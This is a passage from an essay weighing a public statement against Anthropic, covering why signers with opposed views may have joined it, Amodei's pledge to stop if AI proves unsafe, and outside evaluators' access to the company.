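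The statement has weaknesses as evidence too. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including Soares, who wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go as fast as possible. A single shared interest can't explain why both men signed, but they may not agree on much. The phrase "self-serving regulation", for example, can appeal both to people who think Anthropic wants too many rules and to people who think it wants too few. Pinker also signed, but he may not have changed his mind about what machines will want, since he could object to a company ignoring its own warnings without believing them himself. Anthropic defends itself by denying that the world would be safer without it, and showing that it acts against its warnings doesn't refute that.

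Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". He stated the condition in advance, but the company itself would judge whether it had been met, at a time when stopping would cost shareholders an enormous amount of money. He has also begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. If they can publish their findings without the company's permission, other people could also judge whether the condition had been met.
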